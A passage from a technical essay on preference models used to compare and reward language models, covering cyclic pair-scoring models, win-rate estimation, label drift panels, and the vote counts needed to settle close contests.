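If the second number is always 1, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. But it can also produce a cycle. With A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), the scores for A over B, B over C and C over A are all 0.87, so each of these preferences occurs about 70% of the time.

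This version processes each response once and then combines the lists with little computation. Models that process the two responses together, such as PairRM, can also learn cycles, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that the computation they need grows with the square of the number of candidates. To compare 64 responses with each other, such a model has to process 2,016 pairs.

A pair-scoring model can score a new policy if the developer chooses the opponents. The developer samples responses from the new policy, pairs them with responses from a reference policy, and averages the predicted probabilities of winning. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* describes a training method that averages s instead, which gives more credit for decisive wins and so does not estimate a win rate. For example, a response with scores of 3, −1.2 and −1.2 against three opponents has a positive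 average score of 0.2, but its average predicted probability of winning is 47%.

Pairwise labels are enough to train these models, but the labels must cover the kinds of pairs the new policy will create. Unlike Bradley–Terry, a flexible pair-scoring model cannot infer a comparison from two responses' results against a shared opponent, so it has to rely on the new pair's similarity to pairs in the log. Formenti and colleagues warn that labels do not directly constrain such a model outside the region they cover, and that training a policy against it can favor the responses it overrates.

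The added flexibility may also bring little benefit. Bakshi and colleagues fitted a general preference model, which represents each language model as a list of numbers, to Arena votes. On votes not used for fitting, it reduced prediction error by at most about 0.02%, and it did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs of language models absent from the fitting data. Their small correction for similar models did better because it used information about which models were related. These results concern overall win rates between language models, but preferences between individual responses may contain more cycles.

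Pair-scoring models also do not make labels more stable. They have no input for a third response or for what the annotator read earlier, so they return the same probability for a pair regardless of either.

### Cheaper safeguards

Most developers will not run a full relabeling experiment or collect thousands of three-way rankings. The easiest precaution is to store more with each label: every response shown, their positions, whether the annotator chose or ranked, an anonymous annotator code, the time, and the previous tasks. If the software picked the set at random, the log should also include the probability of picking that set, which makes later weighting much easier.

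Storing the full set also allows later analyses. Corrêa and colleagues warn against collecting choices from large sets and breaking them into smaller comparisons, as was done for some widely used similarity datasets. A developer who kept only the pairs from a nine-way ranking could not check whether the other seven responses had influenced the preference in each pair.

A panel of unchanged pairs can reveal drift between batches. The developer picks, say, 50 pairs with fairly even results and collects 30 labels per pair in every batch, mixing the pairs in with the regular tasks. The resulting 1,500 labels per batch are almost enough to detect a five-point change in an average share that starts near 60%. For each pair, the developer should track something with a consistent meaning, such as how often people prefer the longer response, so that a growing taste for brevity does not cancel out in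 the average. The panel should include near-copies as well as unrelated responses. Annotators who see the panel repeatedly may remember their answers, so some of the labels should come from people who are new to the pairs.

An unchanged panel tests only whether old pairs get the same labels. It provides no evidence about how old responses would do against new ones, so the developer should also have annotators compare some old responses with each new model's responses.

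It may also help to let annotators reject every response. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) trains a reward model on choices that include this option, so that a score shows both whether a response is acceptable and whether it is better than the alternatives. The method still assumes IIA, which the paper describes as tolerable for its purpose but not for tasks with closely related responses. The standard for rejection can change over time, as it did for "both are bad" votes on Arena, so these choices need a panel too.

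The best safeguard when choosing between two models is to compare them directly, especially when the predicted result is close. A predicted win rate of 55% corresponds to log-odds of only 0.2, which is about how much Jev's choices shifted when an unrelated label was added. At 80%, the log-odds would have to shift by 1.39 to change the winner. A developer can therefore often use old labels to rule out a clearly worse model and collect new labels for the close contests.

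The number of votes needed to settle a close contest depends on the true margin. If the new model would win 60% of the time, about 195 direct votes give an 80% chance of showing that it beats the old one. This takes about 780 votes at 55% and about 4,900 at 52%. With a margin that small, the developer may prefer to choose based on cost or speed instead.
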